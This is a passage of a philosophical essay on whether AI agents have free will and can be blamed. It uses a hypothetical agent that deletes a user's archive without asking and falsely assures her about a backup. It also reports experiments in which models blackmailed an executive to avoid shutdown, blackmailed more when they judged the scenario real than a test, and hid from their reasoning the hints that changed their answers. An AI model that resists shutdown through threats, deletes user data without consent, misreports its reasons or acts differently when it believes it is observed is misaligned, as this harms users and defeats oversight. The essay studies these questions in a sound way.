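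$$\text{Open}(a) = \{\, f(s) : \sigma(s) = a \,\}$$

For the state of deciding what to do with the files, this set contains both deleting and asking, even though $f$ gives exactly one act for each exact state.

List thinks determinism is always relative to a level of description in this way. The molecules of the atmosphere may follow deterministic laws while a higher temperature only makes a thunderstorm more probable. Weather forecasters can therefore talk about probabilities without contradicting those laws.

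In the example, the two exact states differ in the next random number. Under greedy decoding, they would have to differ in something else, such as server load. If every exact state that amounted to this agent's state led to deletion, asking would not be open to the agent even at this level. With sampling, too many actions are open. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, even the no-questions agent might produce a question by chance.

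### The three conditions for free will

A roulette wheel described only as "spinning" also has many possible results, but it does not choose one. List therefore makes alternative possibilities one of three conditions for free will, along with intentional agency and causal control.

An intentional agent pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. List uses undemanding definitions, on which a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how things are to be or ranks different ways they could be. A critic may object that language models give inconsistent answers to different users, so their output may not reflect any stable beliefs. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict tokens might still have acquired beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding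 that some individual units inside language models reliably encode positions in space and time. This finding is evidence of something like beliefs, but weaker evidence about goals.

List argues that agents have alternative possibilities because we can't explain what they do in terms of their goals without assuming that they had options. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter could choose from several parties, compared them in some way and chose one on that basis. The user who lost her archive wants to know why the agent deleted her files rather than asking her first, and if we answer by citing its goals, we assume that it could have asked.

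Causal control requires that the agent's goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. List applies the same test to whether a committee member's intention caused him to raise his arm. For an AI system, List asks whether its actions vary more systematically with its goals or with its low-level states. If an AI agent deletes a user's files to free up space, the exact pattern of numbers inside its network led to the deletion, but countless other patterns would have done so too. If those patterns share a tendency to put free space ahead of the user's files, that tendency explains more than any one pattern does.

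### Testing whether a system chooses

List's test is whether we can best explain a system as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. The test adapts Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and goals and see how well we can predict it. For Dennett, a system we can successfully predict this way is an intentional system by definition. List treats success only as evidence, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

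In a 2024 draft, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system in this way. In the later version, List asks for good explanatory reasons but still wants the explanation in terms of choice to be clearly superior to its rivals. The wording matters because there is always at least one rival explanation of what an AI agent does, namely the calculation itself.

A chess computer fails the test because we can explain its play just as well without mentioning choice. We can say that it considers the legal moves and chooses the best, but we can also say that it follows a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each position on the board. List notes that one could reply that if we can state the rule only by mentioning what the program is trying to maximise, we haven't eliminated the idea of choosing.

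An agent built on a language model is a better candidate for having choices than a chess computer, because nobody could follow the billions of operations that lead it to delete a file. List thinks that if a system is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible, we have the same reason to ascribe choices to it as to people. But we could also explain the agent's behaviour without citing either goals or individual operations. Keshet characterises language models as probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, learned from data. On that approach, we might say that the agent deleted the files because contexts like this one usually led to deletion in its training. To show that goals explain more, a defender of List would need cases in which the agent keeps pursuing an aim by new means when circumstances change, such as finding another way to free up space after the user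 locks the folder.

List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, but he still chooses it. Similarly, a user might know that a careful AI agent will ask before it deletes anything. If we can predict what the agent will do because we know its goals, our success supports the claim that it chooses.

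Another doubt is that many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. Sven Nyholm argues that we should see such systems as collaborating with the humans who start and supervise them. List answers that a system can have free will while it is choosing, even if it does nothing the rest of the time, like an animal that hibernates. Initiative also comes in degrees. A drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance would have a lot of it. The agent in the stopped payment could act only because it was already handling the user's bills, but it also showed some initiative, since nobody had told it to look for fraud.

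### Martela's claim about existing agents

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela thinks that current AI agents already meet List's three conditions. His 2025 paper (abstract in Neuroscience News, *Does AI Have Free Will?*) discusses Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either one's behavior is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He thinks the same is true of today's language-model agents in general.

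Martela says that Voyager and Spitenik have "functional free will", which means that we can't understand their behaviour without assuming free will. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or have "physical free will", which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of causes. Because Spitenik is fictional, only Voyager can support the claim about existing systems. Martela would also have to show that no other explanation of its behaviour is viable, which is harder than showing that an explanation in terms of goals is useful.

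List aims to explain how we could find out whether an AI system has free will, not to show that any current system has it. He rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that an AI system could lack.

List names Maier as the closest forerunner of his argument. In a 2023 article, Maier argued that AI systems can have free will because we can apply decision theory to them, treating them as agents that choose between options. Both hold that agents have their own kind of possibility, distinct from physical possibility.

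### What "can" holds fixed

List's agential possibility is one way of deciding which facts to hold fixed. David Lewis made the general point in a 1976 paper on time travel. An ape can't speak Finnish, but Lewis could, since he had the right sort of larynx and brain. In another sense he couldn't, since he had never learned it. Both claims about Lewis are true because saying that someone can do something means that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are.

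Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, uses this point against incompatibilists. They hold fixed the whole past and all the laws of nature, and often describe whatever is still possible as "really" possible. Knowles replies that holding more facts fixed doesn't make a possibility more real. If we also held the future fixed, only what actually happens would be possible, whether or not determinism is true.

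Knowles proposes holding fixed everything about the agent's situation except its will, meaning its character, values, aims and desires. A person can do otherwise if the rest of her situation leaves another act open. Knowles defends this by looking at how excuses work. "Anyone would have done the same in my circumstances" is a good excuse if even a saint would have done it, but a poor one if the circumstances include the speaker's own greed, because then it means only that anyone exactly like her would have done it. Similarly, the fact that any copy with the same goals would have deleted the files does not excuse the agent that deleted the archive. A broken messaging tool could excuse it, because then even the most considerate agent could not have asked.

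Knowles points out that a view like this can give different answers from a conditional analysis, though critics often treat it as one. Suppose someone has hypnotised a man so that he doesn't want to go for a walk. He would go if he wanted to, so the conditional is true. But Knowles asks whether anything outside the man's will rules out the walk. The hypnosis comes from outside his will, so Knowles holds it fixed, and given the hypnosis he isn't free to walk.

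Knowles agrees with List that explaining behaviour requires alternatives. If agents never had more than one option, "people always choose the best option" and "people always choose the worst option" would both be trivially true. But Knowles doubts that List holds the right facts fixed. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we begin with his options, which are the flavours on sale, and then use his tastes to work out which one he will choose. List, by contrast, includes preferences among the facts that determine which acts are possible. Knowles also thinks fine physical detail can affect what someone can do. For example, whether a thief can bend a piece of shiny metal with his teeth depends on whether it is gold.

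This disagreement matters for AI agents whose goals settle what they do. The table assumes that any random numbers come from a pseudo-random routine.

| Agent that deleted the files | Exact past and laws held fixed | Agent's state held fixed (List) | Everything except the will held fixed (Knowles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might have asked with a different random number | could not have asked | could have asked | could have asked |
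| Has goals that lead to deletion in every exact state | could not have asked | could not have asked | could have asked |
| Has a broken messaging tool | could not have asked | could not have asked | could not have asked |

On List's model, the second agent has no alternative because its goals permit only one action. An agent that protected its user's files with perfect consistency would therefore lack free will for the same reason. List might answer that any good theory of the agent would still count deleting the files as one of its options. That is plausible, but it brings his view closer to Knowles's, since the agent's options would then no longer depend on its goals.

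Knowles's answer depends on what counts as part of an agent's will. Knowles treats desires that come from hypnosis or a brain implant as external to a person. Someone who thought of training in the same way would hold the second agent's goals fixed and conclude that it could not have asked.

### Recording and replaying the exact state

Agent-level openness might be only our ignorance of the exact state. Knowles insists that "freedom is not contingent on ignorance" and mentions that Elzein and Pernu's *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock* (2017) uses this point against List. The point is especially awkward for software because an engineer who has saved an agent's exact state can see that the next random number is 0.41, announce the deletion before it happens and replay it afterwards, whereas nobody can record the exact state of a human brain.

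List replies that openness at the agent's level doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The engineer knows that the system is in exact state 1, but state 2 still involves the same beliefs, goals and options as state 1 and leads to a question. List adds that treating the lowest level as the only real one would be arbitrary, because we don't consider DNA, ecosystems or institutions less real than electrons.

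This is a good answer to the charge of ignorance. But given only that someone has shuffled a pack of cards, many different cards could be on top, and that remains true even for a person who has peeked. To show that the agent's openness matters for free will when the pack's doesn't, List has to rely on the claim that we best explain the agent, unlike the pack, in terms of choices.

The agent's free will could still depend on our ignorance. List says we may ascribe choices to a system if explaining it without goals is practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends on our tools. If researchers learned to explain every deletion without mentioning goals, it would be strange for the agent to lose its free will when nothing about it had changed. List's account of causal control gives a better answer. The engineer's recording explains why this run ended in deletion, but it doesn't show what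 this run has in common with the many others that end the same way. If they share a goal, that goal remains the better explanation however good the tools become.

Others object that List's alternatives aren't as open as he claims. With a pseudo-random routine, the system would have been in exact state 2 only if the seed had been different, and so only if the past had been different. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares List's view in this respect with older compatibilist views that give up the fixity of the past or the laws. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on the hypothetical kind of possibility that he criticises in others. List can reply that the past needn't have been different at the agent's own level, because the agent would have had the same beliefs and goals and received the same messages. This reply distinguishes his view from the conditional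 analysis, which depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, but an incompatibilist who requires the whole past to be held fixed will not accept it.

Critics also disagree about the model. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that it is formally consistent but think it falls short philosophically. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible for agents too. The two-state example contains no contradiction, so such an argument needs a further premise to connect the levels. A natural one is that an agent can never do what its exact state rules out. Incompatibilists find this obvious, but List denies it, and the example doesn't support either side.

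### Control over which future occurs

Even if both futures are open to the agent, it may not control which one occurs. In the two-state model, as in the thousand reruns of the deletion, the outcomes differ only because the random number differs, so Keshet's objection that random sampling is neither choice nor authorship still applies at the agent's level. Knowles accepts that open alternatives aren't enough for freedom. If a chemical reaction in outer space could have either of two results, both are compatible with the situation of everyone on Earth, but nobody on Earth has a choice between them.

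List's third condition is meant to supply the missing control, but it conflicts to some extent with the second. The agent's goal controls the deletion only if the agent also deletes the files in similar circumstances when it has that goal, but asking is possible at the agent's level only if the agent sometimes asks while having the same goal. If the agent deletes with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.3, the goal makes deletion likely but not certain.

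A defender could say that the alternatives are open while the agent is deciding and that its control begins once it has formed an intention. If the agent writes "I'll remove the old folders now" and then almost always removes them, its plan controls the act. But the agent then controls how it carries out the plan, while whether it forms that plan or a plan to ask first is still a matter of chance.

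A better reply starts from List's discussion of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. List thinks that Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The alternative was open, and Luther strongly endorsed the option he took. An AI agent could be in a similar position. Suppose that in the stopped payment case, the agent's aim of protecting the user's money gave it a 0.99 probability of holding the payment back. Paying was still open to it, but it did what its aim supported. We would call the payment a slip in the rare run where it paid the fraudster, but the small chance of a slip hardly makes the usual result an accident.

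This reply works less well for the deleted archive. If the agent aimed both to free space and to protect the user's files, then either act would have expressed something it cared about, and the draw determined which one occurred. The user could fairly complain that the agent's aims made deletion so likely, but it is harder to say that the agent controlled whether it deleted her files that day.

### Free will without moral responsibility

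List regards free will as a descriptive notion. On his view, a system has free will if a certain kind of explanation fits it, which requires neither consciousness nor a grasp of morality. He thinks corporations arguably have free will as well. Moral responsibility is normative, and List holds that free will is necessary for it but not sufficient, as his example of the great apes illustrates. Martela agrees. The agent that deleted the archive could therefore have chosen, in List's sense, between deleting and asking without understanding why it was wrong to mislead the user about the backup.

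## Responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Incompatibilists, defenders of the conditional analysis and List disagree about whether the agent could have asked before it deleted the archive, but they mostly agree that the answer matters for blame. Harry Frankfurt denied that it does. If he was right, step (2) of the argument against resentment is false, and the user's complaint doesn't depend on what else the agent could have done.

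### Frankfurt's case and a standby program

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) begins with a man called Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his own decision, fear alone moves him and we excuse him. If he would have given in to the threat but in fact acts only on his earlier decision, we judge him as if nobody had threatened him. Frankfurt concludes that we excuse coerced people because of what moved them to act, not because they had no alternative.

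A critic can answer that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. Frankfurt lets the reader choose whichever method she thinks would remove Jones's ability to do otherwise, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him or withhold praise for that reason, because everything happened as it would have if Black had not been there.

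The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) cites a less strange example, in which Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, which is where her instructor wants to go. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally steered the car herself, even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

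In an AI version, suppose that the company behind the archive agent wants its customers' disks cleared. It installs a standby program that reads what the agent writes. If the agent begins to write a question to the user, the program will change the values inside the agent's network until the agent plans to delete the files and does so. In fact, the agent writes "I'll remove the old folders now" and removes them without the program ever having to act.

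On most of the accounts so far, this agent could not have asked. The conditional analysis gives that result because trying to ask would have set off the program. Knowles would count the program as part of the agent's situation, and List would presumably include it in any good description of the agent's surroundings. But an engineer could uninstall the program, rerun the agent with the same weights, context and noise, and watch it delete the files in the same way. The program therefore makes no difference to whether, or how much, the agent is at fault. The company's filter is different because it blocked a question that the agent had actually written.

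The comparison shows only that the standby program doesn't excuse the agent, not that the agent was blameworthy to begin with. A similar program could guard a thermostat's setting and never have to act, and nobody would blame the thermostat. Likewise, if a bank's software would have blocked the payment anyway, that doesn't change how much thanks the user owes the agent for stopping it.

### Whether an alternative remains

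Defenders of step (2) reply that Jones could have done otherwise. Philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions point out that Jones keeps his general abilities, since Black never touches him. Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that stories like Frankfurt's should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives. But with the standby program running, the agent keeps only its general ability to ask questions, and incompatibilists require more than that.

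Another reply is that Jones had a smaller alternative. He could not have avoided the act, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*, because Black might have had to make him do it. John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are enough for responsibility. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled what Jones did, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he did without interference. Some defenders answer that the flicker matters because it indicates that nothing determined Jones's choice.

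The main objection, which David Widerker, Kane and Ginet developed in different forms, concerns how Black knows when to step in. He needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way after giving the sign. Frankfurt had noted that Black's predictions don't require determinism. Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way, even if nothing determined the twitch. But the objection still applies to the step from the twitch to the decision.

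The same dilemma arises for the standby program. If the agent's random numbers come from a pseudo-random routine, the program could calculate the agent's next words before the agent produces them. But the weights, the context and the noise then already determine the deletion, and an incompatibilist will say that the agent isn't responsible whether or not the program is there. If the numbers come from an undetermined physical source, the program can't predict what the agent will write before the draw, so until then the agent might still begin to ask.

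Fischer accepts the first possibility and doesn't assume that Jones is responsible in a deterministic world. He claims only that if Jones isn't responsible, Black can't be the reason, because Black had no effect on anything. Yet Black's presence is what removes the alternatives in the example. Something can therefore make an act unavoidable without affecting responsibility for it, which is enough to cast doubt on step (2).

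Other defenders of Frankfurt build cases without determinism. In one by Pereboom, Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might not. Nothing determines whether one will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if it detected such a reason, but none occurs to him and he cheats without the device's help. We can copy this case by having any sentence the agent writes about the user's interests activate the standby program. The agent might have written such a sentence, but that would only have triggered the program, and the user would have lost her files anyway.

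A third kind of case blocks the alternatives in advance. David Hunt imagines that every neural pathway to another decision is blocked, but the process that produces the actual decision never meets a block. Critics reply that closing every other path looks much like determining the choice. They are plainly right about the simplest version for a language model, in which an engineer stops the sampler from picking any token that would begin a question. The agent's probability of asking then falls from 0.3 to 0, and the probability of its other option rises from 0.7 to 1.

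The engineer can avoid this by leaving the probabilities alone and overwriting the result only if the draw selects asking. In the story, it selected deleting, so nothing was overwritten. An incompatibilist can still say the number might have been higher. But a higher number would not have been something the agent did, and libertarians themselves don't think a random draw gives an agent control. So for AI agents, pointing to the draw does little to defend step (2).

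These cases leave open whether determinism undermines responsibility. Black makes Jones's act unavoidable without causing it, whereas determinism, if true, works through the causes that actually produce the act. The archive agent's weights led to the deletion and, together with the other inputs, ruled out anything else, while the standby program was only in reserve. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer allows for this difference when he explains how an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's examples. Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with a weaker one, that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. To apply this to an AI agent, we need to know which of an act's actual causes excuse the agent.

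Susan Wolf accepts part of Frankfurt's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that praise doesn't require the ability to do otherwise but blame does. If a person's character leaves her no option except the right one, the power to act badly would not make her freer. But it would be unreasonable to blame someone who was psychologically unable to do what reason required. On her view, an agent that could not have let the fraudulent payment through might still deserve praise, while the no-questions agent could not deserve blame. Praise and blame would both also require an agent capable of acting for moral reasons.

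### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which doesn't, and argue that responsibility requires only guidance control. Sally has guidance control over the car when she steers it to the right, even though she can't make it go left. Part of the account's appeal is that responsibility no longer depends on physics. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer writes that our status as agents shouldn't depend on "the subtle ruminations of theoretical physicists". By the same reasoning, the user shouldn't need to know whether the agent's random numbers came from a quantum device to decide whether to resent the agent.

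An agent has guidance control of an act when the act comes from a process that is its own and that responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, by which they mean whatever actually produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation. (It counts as the agent's own only if the agent has taken responsibility for it, a condition that matters mainly for cases of manipulation.) Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two tests for responding to reasons:

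- **Recognition.** There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- **Reaction.** There is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and it does otherwise for that reason.

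Their example of recognition is a person who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have recognised that as a reason not to buy it. But if she would not have recognised the same reason at $6 million, her pattern of recognition would make no sense, and we would doubt that she was responsible for buying the ticket. In the deleted archive case, we could keep the agent as it is and vary what the user tells it about her files. The table lists three possible results.

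| How the agent behaves when the user's reasons vary | Recognition | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that photos, contracts and medical records all matter to her, but asks only about the medical records | passes | passes |
| Sees a reason to ask if she would lose 500 family photos but not if she would lose 600, and asks when it sees one | fails | passes |
| Notes every time that she would mind losing the files, then deletes them without asking | passes | fails |

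The agent in the first row passes even though it often ignores a good reason. Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she wouldn't stop waltzing even if she heard that her mother had been badly hurt. She would admit that she ought to stop, and she would stop for $1,000 or more. Her pattern of responses is sane, if unattractive, and she is responsible for continuing to dance.

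Fischer and Ravizza think a single reaction is enough because they regard reactivity as "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism which can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many critics reject this even for people. It is even less plausible for a language model, because training can produce a very specific habit. An agent that has learned to stop whenever a message mentions medical records may still be unable to stop for any other reason.

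Classical compatibilists used the conditional "it would have asked if it had chosen to" to show that the agent could have asked. Fischer and Ravizza use a different conditional, "this mechanism would have led it to ask if there had been other reasons," to describe the process that actually led to the deletion. The situations with other reasons don't have to be open to the agent. An engineer testing the archive agent can therefore switch off the standby program, which played no part in the deletion, and see whether the rest of the system asks when the user's reasons change. If it does, the agent had guidance control when it deleted the files, even though the program would have prevented it from asking. Schlosser also varies an agent's reasons, but he uses the results as evidence of an ability to do otherwise.

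Under this test, the no-questions agent isn't responsible for failing to ask, because no reason the user could give would lead it to ask. The test also explains why a person who acts on a severe phobia is often not responsible, without relying on her lack of alternatives.

Some critics find it odd that blame should depend on reasons that weren't there. Suppose determinism is true and a person tells a lie, knowing it is wrong. If we replay the same situation with the same past, she ignores that reason again. The evidence that she had guidance control is that she would have reacted to a different reason, such as the risk of being caught, but we blame her for ignoring the reason she had. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that her reactions in other situations are evidence of a general capacity, which she had when she lied. How convincing this is depends on whether the capacity to react to one reason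 to do otherwise is a capacity to react to any such reason.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza describe a drug addict who would resist his craving only if he had an exceptionally strong reason. They say such a reason would give him more energy and focus, so a different mechanism would be operating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that they give no principled basis for saying so. An engineer can hold an agent's weights fixed, but that doesn't settle what the mechanism is, because the deletion also depended on the developer's instructions and on whether the agent reasoned in writing first. If we count the developer's line about keeping disks tidy as part of the mechanism, we have to test the agent with that line in place. If we leave it out, we may find that the agent responds to reasons it would never have responded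 to in the user's session.

Todd and Tognazzini think an agent could pass both tests and still not be responsible. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise that everyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise that yours is. His pattern of recognition is understandable apart from this gap, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require a perfect pattern, so he passes. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. If we say instead that the gap disqualifies his whole pattern, he also escapes blame for slapping other people, even though he can recognise the reason not to.

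AI agents may well have gaps like this. An agent might give proper weight to users' interests in almost every folder but treat anything in a folder named "temp" as worthless, whatever the user says about it. If she kept her archive there, the agent could not recognise the reason that applied to her files. One repair that Todd and Tognazzini consider would require the agent to be able to recognise the actual reason against what it did. The test would then focus on her folder and her lack of a backup. The false assurance needs a separate test, because an agent might respond well to reasons for keeping files and badly to reasons for telling the truth.

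### Wallace's general powers

R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) starts from fairness and does not appeal to mechanisms. To hold someone responsible is to hold her to a moral demand, so it is fair only if she has the powers she needs to meet that demand. Wallace names two: the power to grasp and apply moral reasons, and the power to govern her conduct by them.

These are general powers, so a person who can grasp why promises matter keeps that power while she is breaking one. Determinism, if true, doesn't deprive people of these powers. Wallace can also explain why everyday excuses seem to support step (2). When we excuse a small child or someone with a severe compulsion, we may notice that they had no alternative. But they also lack other important capacities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, citing Wallace, and that lack could be what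 excuses them.

An incompatibilist will ask how it can be fair to blame someone who had the power in general but could not have used it on that occasion. Wallace replies that many ordinary excuses work by showing that the person didn't break a moral demand, rather than that he couldn't have done otherwise. A man who is pushed and treads on your hand hasn't broken the demand to treat you with consideration, because he didn't choose to tread on it. A person who coldly chooses to hurt you has broken it even if determinism is true. This answers the objection only for someone who already thinks that a general power makes a demand fair.

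For an AI agent, the important question is whether it grasps the reasons for what it does. An agent that asks before deleting files because its instructions contain a rule about deletion may not understand what the rule is for. We would have better evidence that it grasps the reason if it also hesitated to overwrite a user's only draft or cancel a booking she couldn't get back, without a rule for either. It should also proceed without hesitating when she has plainly agreed. Unlike a thermostat, a language model can at least discuss such cases fluently, but that doesn't show whether it applies what it writes to its own acts.

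It is also unclear what has the power, because the same weights can produce a scrupulous assistant or a reckless one depending on the instructions. If the power belongs to the weights, the archive agent may have had it even though nothing in the user's session could have brought it out. Wallace's account was made for people, whose character doesn't usually change with what they have just read. For AI agents, it seems safer to focus, as Fischer and Ravizza do, on what actually produced the act.

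### Experiments on language models and moral reasons

To find out whether a model responds to moral reasons, experimenters can adapt Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. The model should act differently when they change something morally important, such as whether the user has other copies of her files, and act the same when they change only something unimportant, such as the wording of a question. An agent that always asks before deleting is a safe product, but its caution is not evidence that it recognises a reason, and neither is the behaviour of an agent that changes course whenever anything changes.

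Cheung, Maier and Lieder made both kinds of comparison with moral advice in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Their first study compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. Where a rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models were more biased than people towards doing nothing.

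The second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of the wording, so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. For example, a model might advise against deleting files when asked "Should I delete them?" and against keeping them when asked "Should I keep them?" The human participants did not show this tendency. The models behaved the same way in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. A fourth study compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and the results suggested that this training probably produced the biases.

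This is a serious failure of the recognition test. A preference for "no" is easy to describe, but it isn't a pattern of recognising reasons, because the reasons stay the same when the question is reversed. The failure is only partial, though. People are also biased towards inaction, and we don't conclude that they can't recognise moral reasons. The models' altruistic answers are compatible with some sensitivity to other people's interests. And the studies concern advice and judgements, not what an agent does when working with a user's files.

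A weaker test can give a more favourable result, as in an earlier study, *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024). Porter gave language models moral dilemmas and then introduced personal relationships, social pressure or a prompt to reconsider. Porter counted a revised judgement as evidence of responsiveness to reasons, and would have counted an unchanging judgement as evidence against it. But social pressure is often no reason to change a moral judgement. A person who gives up a correct view because others pressure her is failing to respond to reasons, and a model that keeps its judgement under pressure may be doing better than one that changes it. Porter also treats revisions as signs that a model felt the discomfort of inconsistency, which a changed answer can't establish.

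*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested how models act by giving 16 of them, from several developers, control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, much like Matilda at the dance, who sees what she ought to do and carries on.

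The researchers also told the models not to use personal information as leverage. Blackmail became less common but didn't disappear. So the models could behave differently, which is relevant to the reaction test. But this change alone doesn't show that they reacted to a moral reason. They may have just followed an instruction, and an instruction to be polite might have changed their emails just as reliably.

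The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. A real victim gives an agent more reason to hold back, so a model responding to the harm should have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers didn't assign the model's belief, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. But it does make good conduct in tests weaker evidence that a model responds to moral reasons, because the model may be responding to the test.

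A model's account of its reasons can't settle the matter either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The questions mostly tested knowledge rather than moral judgement. Still, if a model can leave out what changed its answer, the archive agent's sentence about freeing up space may not give the reason it deleted the files. And if it had written that the user would mind losing them, that would not by itself show that it recognised a reason.

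The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with more capable ones, so we can't infer from the percentages how often a current agent would fail. Greater capability doesn't by itself make success likely, since a model can get better at finding ways to finish a task without giving more weight to the people it affects. To find the relevant kind of improvement, researchers would have to repeat both comparisons with newer models, testing what the models do as well as what they advise, in settings the models don't believe are tests.

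Differences in how agents behave outside experiments would be harder to interpret. Suppose that some agents in a large group attack another company's computers and the rest don't. The agents that stayed out may have seen that the attack was wrong, but they might instead have been busy with something else, missed the messages about it or happened to sample different outputs. We would have evidence that agents respond to moral reasons if they stayed out when the attack would harm someone and joined when its target had agreed to it, with everything else the same.

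## Whether training excuses an AI agent as manipulation excuses a person

Suppose that the agent could, in whatever sense responsibility requires, have asked the user before it deleted her archive, and that it responds well to moral reasons. Someone might still excuse it because other people gave it the goal it acted on. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* quotes a 1963 story by Richard Taylor that shows why. A physiologist has wired a man to an instrument and can give him any volition by pressing a button. The physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands, aims it at a passer-by and gives him the volition to pull the trigger. The man does what he wills, and if he had willed to hold his fire, he would have held it. But Taylor thinks he is a puppet, because his will came from someone else.

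### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

Compatibilists now usually ask for more than an unimpeded will, so Pereboom describes a man who meets their stricter conditions too. Professor Plum responds to reasons, approves of his own motives and kills a woman called White for selfish ends. Pereboom tells the story in four versions, which differ in how Plum became so selfish:

1. Neuroscientists who can stimulate his brain remotely press a button just before he starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and without it he would not have killed her.
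2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason in this way.
3. He grew up in a community whose training made him egoistic.
4. Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him egoistic, with no manipulators involved.

Many people excuse Plum in Case 1. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so we should excuse him in Case 4 too. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in every case. If that is right, determinism would excuse everybody.

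Alfred Mele's zygote argument gets there in fewer steps. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe its main character, the goddess Diana, who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring the event about. The argument is then:

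(1) Ernie is not responsible for what he does.

(2) Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from people in the same universe whose zygotes formed in the usual way.

(3) So those people aren't responsible for what they do either.

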